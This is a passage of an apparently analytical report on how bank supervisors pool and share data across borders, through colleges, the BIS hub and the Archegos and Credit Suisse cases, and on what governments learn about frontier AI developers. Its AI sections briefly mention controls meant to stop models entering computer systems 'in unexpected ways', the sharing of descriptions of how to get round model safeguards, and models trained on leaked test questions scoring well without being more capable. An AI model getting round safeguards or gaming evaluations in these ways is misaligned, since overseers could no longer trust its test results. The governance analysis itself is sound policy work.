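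Memoranda of understanding help with these doubts, but they cannot override national law, and nobody can enforce them in court. The 2015 case studies include at least one report of authorities refusing to share information despite having signed such agreements. Some supervisors got round the legal limits by talking rather than relying on formal documents. This may work well between people who know each other, but it leaves little for an absent colleague or a successor to consult.

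Colleges did worst at preparing for crises. Many large banks have a separate crisis management group, in which supervisors and other authorities plan what to do if the bank fails. These groups had taken over much of the crisis planning, and most home supervisors that ran both a college and a crisis group had no formal rules for passing information between the two. Host supervisors outside the core colleges had already complained in 2015 that they heard little from the crisis groups.

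Most hosts believed they had useful information for crisis planning, but in 2017 most described their part in colleges' discussions of it as "limited contribution" or "no contribution". Home supervisors were partly responsible, since many hosts said they had not been told clearly what to contribute. Hosts could also have done more. Some attended only once every two years or less often, and home supervisors complained in the case studies that hosts sometimes raised important issues only after the bank's managers had left the room.

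### What changes when the law requires sharing

European Union law requires supervisors to cooperate in colleges. Two European Commission regulations from April 2025 set out the details. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) covers membership and what supervisors must share, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025) covers procedure.

| | Basel guidelines | EU rules |
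|---|---|---|
| Membership | The home supervisor chooses | The home supervisor must invite the supervisors of all the bank's EU subsidiaries and significant EU branches |
| Information sent in by one member | The home supervisor decides what each group receives | The home supervisor must pass it on. If it thinks a member does not need the information, it must first consult that member and give it the key points |
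| Warning signs | Members should share the main risks promptly | Members who assess the group's risks exchange agreed indicators at least once a year |
| Written agreement | Mostly between pairs of authorities | One arrangement for the college, on a common template |
| Capital and liquidity requirements | Each supervisor decides for its own part of the bank | The EU supervisors concerned seek a joint decision |

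The indicators must cover at least capital, liquidity, asset quality, funding, profits and concentration of risk. Supervisors calculate them from returns that all EU banks already file, so the figures are comparable. If something seriously damages the bank, members must update the affected indicators without undue delay.

If the small country is in the EU, these rules give its host supervisor much more. The host has a right to join the college and receives at least an outline of anything another member submits, which makes it harder for the home supervisor to decide alone what is relevant. The host also helps decide how much capital the bank's subsidiary in its country must hold.

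A supervisor outside the EU can only be an observer, and only if its country's secrecy rules are at least as strict as the EU's. The home supervisor may limit its invitation to the parts of a meeting that concern its tasks. Joint decisions do not bind it, though it can contribute to the risk assessment behind them. In the colleges described in 2015, some non-EU hosts contributed, but many did not, including some responsible for significant parts of a bank. The Basel Committee concluded that joint decisions were probably unrealistic between countries without a common legal framework. Governments that wanted to make joint decisions about AI developers would face the same difficulty.

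The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that promotes consistent bank supervision, is a member of these colleges and monitors how they work. In 2023 it asked all of them to assess themselves. The main weaknesses were in sharing early warnings and organising joint work outside the official meetings. The EBA then asked eight colleges for improvement plans, according to its *Supervisory Convergence* (2025). Five delivered them, but the other three did not, because their banking groups were restructuring.

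For its newest report, *Supervisory Convergence* (2026), the EBA closely followed six colleges during 2025 and attended nine of their meetings. Its staff rated cooperation as good overall, and the papers behind the main decisions as generally complete and well reasoned. But the home supervisor was sometimes the main source of information, and in some cases it also asked most of the questions. Some papers arrived only shortly before the meeting, and some colleges settled parts of their joint decisions mainly in writing, with little discussion of the proposed amounts.

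The six colleges are a small, non-random sample. The EBA chose them partly for variety and partly because it expected some to have room for improvement, so they may look worse than average. But supervisors may prepare more carefully when the EBA attends.

The agency also found that members still mostly discussed the bank one subsidiary at a time, which can miss problems that affect the whole group. Suppose that three of Bank B's subsidiaries each plan to borrow $8 billion from the parent in an emergency, and the parent has $15 billion available. Each host reports that its subsidiary has a sensible plan, because the parent can cover $8 billion. But if all three subsidiaries need the money at once, they will need $24 billion, which the parent doesn't have. Members would notice the shortfall if they discussed emergency funding for the whole group.

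Several colleges had promised in their improvement plans to organise discussions by risk, so they knew about the problem. The separate EU colleges that deal with money laundering have a similar weakness. In October 2025 the EBA (2025) called them effective for exchanging information, but found that they had yet to deal jointly with problems affecting several parts of a group.

### Trust and control

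Supervisors often say that colleges work because members come to trust each other. They say that members who meet regularly learn what their colleagues need and find that nobody leaks, so they share a little more each year. The Basel Committee called sharing "self-reinforcing" for this reason, and supervisors advised against changing representatives too often.

In the 2015 report's best example, the home supervisor of a G-SIB had confidentiality agreements with the host supervisors but was reluctant to use them. Most of what it told the extended college was already public, and several hosts said frankly that they were learning very little. After considering this, the home supervisor began to share more useful information, and relations in the college improved.

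The same episode also suggests that hosts learn only what the home supervisor decides to tell them. The agreements did not make it share, and the hosts could only complain. They knew something was missing because they recognised the material as public. If the home supervisor had shared most of what it knew but left out one serious problem, they would not have known to object.

The survey results don't show whether contact builds trust between supervisors. In 2017, host supervisors who attended every year judged crisis preparation more favourably than those who came less often. Trust built through contact could explain the difference, but hosts may also attend more often because they find a college useful, or because the home supervisor has given them a place in the core. All the evidence comes from supervisors, who have an interest in showing that their cooperation works.

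Both views are probably right about different things. Repeated contact seems to make the members of a small group more open with each other, but the home supervisor decides who belongs to that group. Even in the EU, where the law limits this discretion and members usually meet at least once a year, home supervisors sometimes drive most of the exchange. The EBA regards this as a natural result of their role and wants hosts to be more active. More active hosts would help with routine matters, but they still could not ask about a problem they had no reason to suspect. Trust built in quiet years also does not remove the home supervisor's reason to delay a warning when the subsidiary has cash that the parent needs.

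Some hosts can also encourage openness by sharing less with supervisors that withhold information. The British authorities, for example, are the home supervisor of HSBC and also host many foreign banks. A foreign supervisor that tells them little about its own bank may get less information about HSBC in return. The small country in the example has no large bank of its own, so it cannot put this pressure on Bank B's home supervisor.

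## Judging whether shared data helped in bank crises

Supervisors created the hub and strengthened the colleges because of the 2008 crisis, so both can be judged partly by what they contributed in later crises. In each case, it helps to ask what the authorities knew, which of them knew it, whether they knew it in time, and whether anyone acted on it. If nobody had the facts, better reporting by the banks might have helped. If the right people had the facts early enough and still did not solve the problem, they probably lacked the will or the power to act, and more data would have made little difference.

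### The euro crisis of 2011

In 2011 investors began to fear that Greece would default on its debts. Hsu recalled that the worry soon spread to Portugal, Ireland, Italy and Spain, and to the banks based there. The hub did not exist yet, but the Senior Supervisors Group was already compiling the Top 20 lists into a report. Hsu called the report "the only way for authorities to see the whole picture" of the financial system's exposures to governments and banks.

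The claim is plausible for exposures to named banks, because the BIS statistics gave only national totals. The lists also came often enough to follow a crisis, since most banks sent them every week. However, most of the banks that reported late in 2012 were in the EU, where the crisis was. The standard lists also left out governments, so supervisors must have added figures on government debt or found them elsewhere. Hsu did not explain which.

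Hsu did not name any decision that anyone made because of the report. The data would have been useful if, for example, it had led a supervisor to tell a bank to lend less to Spanish banks, or to conclude from the totals that the banks it oversaw were safe. He was also speaking twelve years later, as the head of a member authority. His account is good evidence that senior supervisors valued the report, but weak evidence that it changed the course of the crisis.

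### The collapse of Archegos

The former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang ran Archegos Capital Management, a family office (a firm that invests one family's money). It failed on 26 March 2021. McDowell's *The collapse of Archegos Capital Management* names eight large banks that served it. Five of them appear in the list of losses in *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator.

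| Bank | Home country | Loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | Switzerland | 5.5 |
| Nomura | Japan | 2.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | United States | 0.9 |
| UBS | Switzerland | 0.9 |
| Mitsubishi UFJ | Japan | 0.3 |
| Deutsche Bank | Germany | Not listed |
| Goldman Sachs | United States | Not listed |
| Wells Fargo | United States | Not listed |

Archegos bet on share prices through total return swaps, contracts in which the bank pays the fund any rise in a share's price and the fund pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares to offset what it may owe, and the fund puts down a deposit, called initial margin, worth a fraction of the position. Archegos could therefore hold positions worth about six times its capital.

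Archegos spread similar swaps over several banks, none of which knew the total. Regulators got no reports from Archegos, because family offices were exempt from the rules for hedge funds and the United States did not yet require anyone to report swaps of this kind. Morgan Stanley's chief executive complained afterwards that clients like Archegos disclosed less than hedge funds, according to Fortune's *Here's how much big banks have lost so far* (2021).

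Archegos resembles insurer X in the invented table, and the hub's designers wanted to make such cases visible. The banks' four home countries probably all take part in the hub. Nomura is not a G-SIB, but it could be one of the few other banks that report data.

### Whether the template could have shown the danger

The answer depends largely on how the template measures an exposure. Suppose a fund has swaps on $5 billion of the same shares with each of four banks and has given each a deposit of 10 percent. The shares have been rising, and the banks have paid the fund its gains, so the fund owes them nothing. Then the shares fall 27 percent and the fund cannot pay.

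| $ billion | Each bank | Four banks together |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of the swaps | 5 | 20 |
| Amount the fund owes before the fall | 0 | 0 |
| Deposit held | 0.5 | 2 |
| Loss after the fall | 0.85 | 3.4 |

Before the fall, a supervisor who added up what the fund owed would get zero. If banks chose their top 50 counterparties by current exposure, the fund might not appear on any list. Archegos was in a similar position, as its swaps were worth most to it on 23 March, three days before it defaulted.

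Under the FSB's 2011 design, banks would also report potential future exposure, but each bank estimates this with its own model. A bank that assumes it can sell the shares before they fall by more than 10 percent would report zero for this too, because the deposit covers such a fall. Its model probably also leaves out the effect of the other three banks trying to sell the same shares at the same time.

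The face value would have given a better warning. Hsu and colleagues had used this crude measure in their table of bond insurers, and in the example it totals $20 billion. The hub could have found a similar total for Archegos if banks entered the face value of swaps in the template's column for principal and if the fund appeared on their lists. It still would not have known that the swaps were on the same few shares, because the lists name counterparties, not the shares behind each contract. According to an SEC complaint cited by ESMA, Archegos held more than half of the shares of five companies by the end of March, counting its swaps.

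Timing would also have been a difficulty. The face value of Archegos's swaps with banks in the European Economic Area rose by about 365 percent between mid-January and mid-March 2021. If the hub was already working with monthly data by then, a return for the end of January would have missed most of this growth. A return for the end of February would have captured more, but prices began to fall on 22 March. That would have left three weeks at most for banks, national authorities and the hub to prepare and check the figures, and for supervisors to act on them.

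The hub could have been more useful after the default. UBS did not reveal its loss until 27 April, a month later, and the loss surprised investors. Supervisors with a recent list could have identified the banks most likely to have lost money and called them on the day of the default. The public record does not show whether Archegos ever appeared in a hub report, and Hsu did not mention it in his speech.

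### What EU regulators already had

EU rules required banks to report their swaps, and ESMA examined these records after Archegos collapsed. The records covered eight legal entities in six banking groups. By 26 February 2021, Archegos's gross positions with these entities were 2.5 times as large as at the end of 2020, and five shares made up 80 percent of its bets on rising prices. The warning signs were therefore in an official database about a month before the default.

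ESMA also wrote that Archegos's positions were unknown to regulators. Both statements can be true if nobody had searched the database for the firm. ESMA's analysts knew which name to look for in 2022, but in February 2021 a supervisor would have had to pick Archegos out from the many firms that trade derivatives by looking for fast growth or concentrated positions.

The records also became incomplete at the end of 2020, when the British entities that had handled most of the reported trades stopped reporting to the EU system. Archegos's recorded positions therefore dropped in January, just before its actual positions grew fastest. The hub's consolidated data would have avoided this problem, because a Swiss bank's return includes the swaps of its London subsidiary.

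Even a supervisor who saw the total would have had to persuade banks to act on it. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022) reports that bank risk officers doubted such data would prevent another Archegos, and notes that only supervisors received the reports on individual firms. But a supervisor could have asked a bank it oversaw to demand a larger deposit without revealing what other banks had reported.

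Even without knowing the total, the banks could have protected themselves better by requiring larger deposits. In 2019 the average deposit on Credit Suisse's swaps with Archegos fell from 20 percent to 7.5 percent. If shares fall by 27 percent, a bank with a 20 percent deposit loses $7 on every $100 of shares, while a bank with a 7.5 percent deposit loses $19.50, nearly three times as much. Banks that sold their shares late also tended to lose more, though not every bank could have sold first.

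Missing information contributed to the Archegos losses, because nobody had added up the firm's total positions. But Credit Suisse could probably have avoided its largest mistake by acting on what it already knew.

### Credit Suisse and its supervisors

The loss on Archegos was one of several scandals that led clients to lose confidence in Credit Suisse. By March 2023 the bank was close to running out of cash, and on 19 March its rival UBS agreed to buy it with the support of the Swiss state.

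The home supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), had known for years that Credit Suisse was badly run. According to its report *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA inspected the bank 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 problems for it to fix. FINMA classed 113 of these as high-risk or critical. In 2020 it moved the bank to its highest risk rating.

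Important foreign supervisors were also well informed. The core college included the US Federal Reserve and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority. Its members were in contact at least once a month in normal times and almost daily from October 2022, when clients were withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day.

A separate crisis management group planned for the bank's failure. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that FINMA began intensive meetings of the group in the summer of 2022. The plan was to wipe out the shareholders and turn the bank's loss-absorbing bonds into new shares, which would have given it ample capital. FINMA valued the bank twice and discussed the results with the group. It also translated draft legal documents into English so that foreign authorities could prepare to make the Swiss measures enforceable under their own laws. Members received near-final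 documents on 18 March.

*Being ready for cross-border resolution* (Cull, 2026) reports that when FINMA announced the Swiss measures, the Bank of England was preparing to recognise them in UK law. Cull contrasts this with 2008, when authorities tried to coordinate only after the crisis had begun.

Sharing within this group worked well by the first three tests. Its members knew about the danger months in advance and used the time to prepare. The host authorities told the FSB that they were ready to support the plan. The Swiss authorities chose the sale to UBS instead because they thought it was more likely to calm the markets.

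Nobody carried out the plan, so it is hard to know how well it would have worked. Staff at the SEC foresaw legal difficulties. American investors held many of the bonds, and turning these into shares would have counted as a sale of securities under US law. Unless an exemption applied, the bank would have had to register the securities, and the staff thought it would struggle to prepare the disclosures in a weekend. FINMA has said that it would have used the plan if the sale of the bank had fallen through, but a committee of inquiry of the Swiss Parliament (2024) concluded that it remains unclear which solution the authorities would have adopted.

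### What sharing did not fix

This cooperation did not fix the bank's underlying problems. FINMA ordered improvements, demanded more capital and restricted some of the bank's business, but it had no power to fine the bank and no regime for holding senior managers personally responsible. The FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024) added that FINMA's enforcement proceedings could be too cumbersome for a fast-moving crisis, and recommended powers to intervene earlier. A shared warning does not by itself make a company change, so governments that pooled reports on AI developers would need similar powers at home.

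The parliamentary committee also criticized how FINMA had used its existing powers. In 2017 FINMA had eased the effect of a new way of valuing Credit Suisse's subsidiaries. Without this relief, the bank would have fallen slightly short of its capital requirements in 2021 and well short in 2022. A foreign supervisor who checked only whether the bank met its requirements would have been reassured.

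The Swiss authorities also shared information poorly among themselves. The committee found that they did not all know the same things in the autumn of 2022, which may have prevented earlier action, and that the government should have received fuller information. Lawmakers called the regulators secretive and mistrustful, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah (2024). Some supervisors in London and New York may have known more about the bank that autumn than some Swiss ministers did.

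Authorities outside the crisis management group had less warning. As part of the rescue, FINMA ordered the bank to write off bonds with a face value of about 16 billion francs. Authorities in several places, including Hong Kong, then had to reassure investors about similar bonds from other banks. The FSB concluded that home authorities should keep more countries informed, including those a failure would affect only indirectly.

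Most of these findings come from sources with a stake in the conclusions. FINMA was reviewing its own work, and the FSB's members include the authorities involved. Cull works for the Bank of England and sat on the team that wrote the FSB's peer review. The parliamentary committee was more independent, and it held 79 hearings and examined over 30,000 pages. It mainly blamed the bank's managers and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis, which makes its criticism of their coordination more credible.

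The FSB's chapter on Credit Suisse credits the crisis management group and the core college and does not mention the hub. Monthly data would have been too slow to track the run. Credit Suisse had about 230 billion francs of assets that it could quickly turn into cash, enough for roughly 15 days at the worst rate of withdrawals. But the hub could have helped supervisors work out which other large banks would lose money if Credit Suisse failed, which they had been unable to do for Lehman. Whether anyone used the hub for this is not public.

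### What outsiders can find out about the hub

No official evaluation of the hub, or research that openly uses its data, appears to be public. Hsu said the hub supports "leading research" and listed topics such as clearing houses, currency mismatches, and banks' dependence on dollar funding. He described much of this as work for the member agencies. He also discussed a popular trade in US government bonds and futures, but credited the better understanding of it to similar improvements in data collection, not to the hub.

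Research that uses confidential data can still be published. The study of window dressing, for example, used confidential figures from the separate G-SIB assessment. The hub's members could allow similar research, although their lists of named counterparties are more sensitive.

Without such work, outsiders can't tell a useful hub from a useless one. Suppose the hub reports that three banks have claims totalling 54 on insurer X, and their supervisors quietly persuade them to cut the total to 20. When X fails, the banks absorb the loss and the public notices little. Suppose instead that nobody reads the report and X happens to survive. In both cases, outsiders see only that there was no banking crisis. If a crisis does come, they can't tell whether the hub missed the danger or supervisors ignored its warning.

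The members have good reasons for secrecy, since current figures could start a run on a bank or expose companies outside the arrangement. These reasons apply less to old data. Publishing some of the exposures from 2011 would be very unlikely to start a run today, and it would let others test Hsu's claim about the euro crisis. The members could also let an outside reviewer read the reports in confidence and publish a judgement, much as the Swiss parliamentary committee did for Credit Suisse.

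An evaluation would matter most to those outside the arrangement. Member supervisors can judge for themselves how well it works, but a government deciding whether to join has to rely on what they say. Tissot and Bese Goksu wrote in 2017 that further steps in international data sharing would depend greatly on the arrangement's operational success.

Hsu suggested that the hub's main benefits come from the work supervisors do together to ask and answer questions, more than from its reports. If he is right, counting the warnings in old reports would undervalue the hub. The Credit Suisse case gives this view some support, since Cull thought that relationships built over many years had helped the Bank of England prepare. But the view is also convenient for a member, because it means a report that missed a crisis would not count against the hub.

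Supervisors who can read the reports have kept the hub going for more than a decade, and the United States renewed its most detailed return in 2025. This is some indirect evidence that supervisors find the data worth having, although banks bear much of the cost of producing them.

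## What governments now learn and share about AI developers

Bank supervisors had a lot of data to pool in 2013 because each could already require its own banks to report. The American, British and Canadian governments rely mainly on what frontier AI developers agree to show them. China and the European Union have made some reporting compulsory.

### What each government receives

Most frontier AI developers are American, and most of the rest are Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Canada and France each have a smaller developer.

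| Government | Developers based there | What it receives | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX | Access to new models before release | Voluntary |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Security assessments and filings on algorithms | Legal duty |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Access to models for testing | Voluntary |
| Canada | Cohere | Cooperation on research and testing | Voluntary |
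| European Union | Mistral | Technical documents, reports of serious incidents, and access to models on demand | Legal duty |

The Chinese duty dates from 2023 and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. The assessments have mostly covered the content a service produces, so the authorities may learn little from them about dangerous capabilities.

Voluntary access can be uncertain. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, eight large developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, check their models before release. The institute then had trouble getting access, according to the Canadian news outlet The Logic. Its American counterpart reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

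Canada's AI safety institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Canada's innovation department, ISED, is consulting on whether to require more openness, including about AI incidents. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* leaves open whether new rules will follow.

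### The American arrangement

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

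The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In November the administration declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government can test each model itself or mostly reads the company's own results, or whether officials may show what they learn to another government. A government that wanted to pool information on AI developers with the United States would not know what the United States could share. Bank supervisors also keep their data secret, but the Federal Reserve publishes the blank form, so anyone can see what kinds of data American banks report.

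The framework may also be less voluntary in practice than in name. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. That gives AI developers a strong reason to cooperate.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small body within the Commerce Department, tests models for the government. It is the latest form of the American AI safety institute. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings on models. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would let politics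 influence the findings, while others hoped it would bring the center more attention and money.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to check themselves, in an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed that, by 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

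The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published commitments requires a company to send its auditor's findings to the government. The auditors could still make later reporting easier, since a government can more easily ask for a document that already exists.

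AI companies tell the government some sensitive things. At the December meeting, the two sides repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials almost certainly had to learn something about the discoveries to judge this. But such occasional disclosures are hard to compare, because each company decides what to raise and when.

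A 2025 California law also requires American developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to a state office.

### The EU as a host with legal powers

The European Commission's AI Office is like a host supervisor in banking, because most of the leading models it oversees come from abroad. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers must keep technical documents on their models and hand them over on request. Those with the most capable models must also notify the Commission, test the models for serious dangers and report serious incidents.

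The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these duties. It can demand information, examine a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, requires their tests to be valid and reproducible. The documents should therefore explain how a company tested its model as well as how the model scored.

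In principle, the AI Office can learn more about a developer than a host supervisor can learn about a global bank. A local subsidiary's books reveal little about the rest of the banking group, but a developer usually sells much the same model everywhere, so information about the model sold in Paris also describes the one sold in Chicago. The AI Office has less power over models that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer in Europe.

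Under the Act, the Commission, including its AI Office, can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate secrecy. The hub's members faced a similar problem and assessed each other's secrecy rules before sharing anything.

### A network for the science of testing

The main forum in which these governments cooperate on testing began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has always had the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The founders planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) says that testing might include "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate".

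The International Network of AI Safety Institutes carried out its first joint test in October and November 2024. It reports that American, British and Singaporean staff gave Llama 3.1 405B three standard sets of questions on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. They met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long the answers could be, which let them discuss how these choices had affected the scores. The exercise required no company secrets, because Meta had released the model for anyone to download and the questions were public.

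Britain, Japan and Singapore led two further exercises. The first examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The second tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States was not listed as a participant in either exercise, though it remained a member of the network.

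In December 2025 the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became the network's coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", a change that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

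The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises independent testers on existing tests that a computer can mark. It recommends marking every model's answers in the same way, but sometimes allows testers to word questions differently for different models, because unsuitable wording alone may make a model do badly.

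The guide does not cover attempts to break through a model's safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for detailed advice on agents. Governments worried about dangerous models would probably most want to compare results from these kinds of tests.

### Whether company secrets pass through the network

There is no public evidence that confidential company data move through the network. The joint tests and the guide don't require such data. In early 2026, members still had not agreed on what evaluators should share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

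The Canadian institute addressed that question in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommending openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It said that descriptions of how to get round a model's safeguards, for example, "could be securely transmitted" to members of the network, but it gave no example of anyone having done this.

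Members might share confidential information without announcing it, but this seems more likely between pairs of governments than across the whole network. The Logic reported in 2024 that Britain and the United States had agreed to share information and develop tests together. That year their institutes also jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Bank supervisors also made most of their confidentiality agreements in pairs, but they had a common framework for the hub as well, and the AI network has published no comparable framework.

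### What Thurnherr would share and withhold

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sets out what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network and sees three benefits in doing so. Sharing helps governments agree on how to test models, so companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. It also earns the two institutes trust abroad and lets other institutes help with the work instead of repeating it.

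The main dangers are leaks and the loss of companies' trust. A company that fears for its secrets may stop sharing them voluntarily. An institute without legal powers can't require it to share them, and may not even know what to ask for.

For information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks two questions. Does it include sensitive research or company secrets? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

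| Decision | Information | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Lessons on running an institute; research plans | Saves others time |
| Share | Standards for testing models and managing risks | Helps countries agree on what to expect of companies |
| Share | Testing software, such as the UK's Inspect | Lets more institutes run tests |
| Share | Definitions of an AI incident | Prepares for a possible international reporting system |
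| Case by case | Early research on safety and testing | Avoids duplication, but may help others build stronger models |
| Case by case | Forecasts of capabilities and risks | Improve foresight, but may show criminals which models are worth stealing |
| Case by case | Detailed testing methods | Can show how to bring out dangerous abilities |
| Case by case | Test results, once the model is on the market | Build trust between institutes, but may upset the developer |
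| Withhold | Test results before release; access to unreleased models | Could help commercial and foreign rivals |
| Withhold | Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Could reveal weaknesses and make theft easier |
| Withhold | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), private training data and algorithms | Could let others copy the model |

Suppose staff at the British institute find in testing that an unreleased model can help an amateur break into hospital computers. The result reveals what a company's secret product can do, so the answer to the first question is yes, and the institute withholds the result. After the model is released, the answer may change from yes to unclear, and the institute can consider sharing the result. By then, criminals may already be using the model against hospitals in Japan or Kenya.

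The two questions cover only the risk of sharing, so a yes rules it out even when another country urgently needs the information. Thurnherr allows some exceptions. The institutes could still tell a close ally, and she thinks they could share less detailed versions of some reports. A short warning that the model makes attacks on hospitals easier would help Japan and Kenya prepare without revealing how the attack works.

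Thurnherr expected her categories to need frequent revision. Some are very broad and group together test results that can differ greatly in sensitivity. She also noted that keeping companies' goodwill would matter less if the two institutes gained the power to demand information. The AI Office now has that power, so it has less reason to fear losing access if it shares information, though its secrecy rules still apply.

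### Other considerations

Thurnherr drew on several earlier studies of the institutes and of international cooperation on AI. Dennis and colleagues proposed four signs that an issue needs international attention: harm that crosses borders, a need for compatible rules, large differences in what governments can do for themselves, and a risk that companies will move to escape regulation. The hospital example shows the first and probably the third, which strengthens the case for at least a short warning. Araujo and colleagues described the first institutes as technical government bodies. A bank supervisor that sees a worrying total can order its bank to cut exposure, but a purely technical institute has to persuade the company or another part of government to act.

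Shared test results can also mislead. The Canadian institute gave the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 percent. If another government reports 87 percent for a rival model, the difference may be due to chance, so governments need to share the margin of error along with the score.

Secrecy also protects the tests themselves. If questions leak and a developer trains its next model on them, the model may score well without being any more capable. A leaked test can therefore become useless, whereas leaking a bank's exposure may do damage but doesn't change the exposure. This gives institutes a reason to keep some questions even from each other. Thurnherr added that if every institute relied on the same methods, all of them could miss the same problem.

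Most members of the network have no leading developer of their own, so they can't offer confidential data in return for what Britain or the United States might share. In banking, a country that can't offer such data stays out of the hub. But these countries can still produce useful information about AI by testing any model that is on sale or free to download, including Chinese ones. Singapore helped to lead joint tests of this kind. Such tests can't replace access before release, but they give these countries information to exchange.

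## Designing a pooled return for AI developers

The governments that oversee frontier AI developers have no common return and no hub to collect it. Several writers on AI oversight have borrowed from bank regulation, but mostly its methods of supervising companies and setting standards, not its way of pooling data.

### What AI proposals have taken from banking

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, suggested that governments could draw on their cooperation over financial stability when regulating AI. He argued that they were less likely to find the right solution without a coordinated response, as Prakash (2024) reports in *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation*. He offered a general aim but no design. The news site Verdict presented financial regulation as his blueprint for AI but also quoted doubters. One thought that countries would never agree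 on AI rules because some wanted to encourage innovation and others wanted to tightly restrict it. Hernández de Cos now runs the BIS, which hosts the hub. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, Hernández de Cos (2026) credits global regulatory cooperation with making banks more resilient.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving AI supervisors the powers of bank supervisors, who can read a bank's internal documents, question its staff, examine new products before launch and choose how to respond. The law would forbid companies to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and help spread good safety practices between companies. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release or, in an extreme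 case, revoke a licence. Wills accepts that supervisors might become too deferential to an industry that pays much better than government, and that their files would attract hackers.

A more recent proposal, Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), covers the whole industry. Mehta argues that existing safety rules apply to one model or release at a time, much as bank rules before 2008 mostly dealt with one bank at a time. A government clearing house would receive reports on dangerous abilities, security breaches and other problems in the models that developers use internally, and would pass each report to a team of specialists. Each model would also receive a risk score, and models with higher scores would need stricter safeguards, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. Each country would run its own clearing house, but all would use the same reporting format.

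International agreement on standards can take many years. Central banks set up the Basel Committee after the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974 and caused losses at American banks. The Committee's first standard on bank capital came 14 years later, after pressure from the United States, which feared that looser rules gave Japanese banks an advantage. Those governments at least agreed on what a banking crisis looked like, but they still disagree about which dangers from AI matter most. However, a data pool requires less agreement than a common safety rule, because its members have to decide what to measure but don't have to decide what to forbid.

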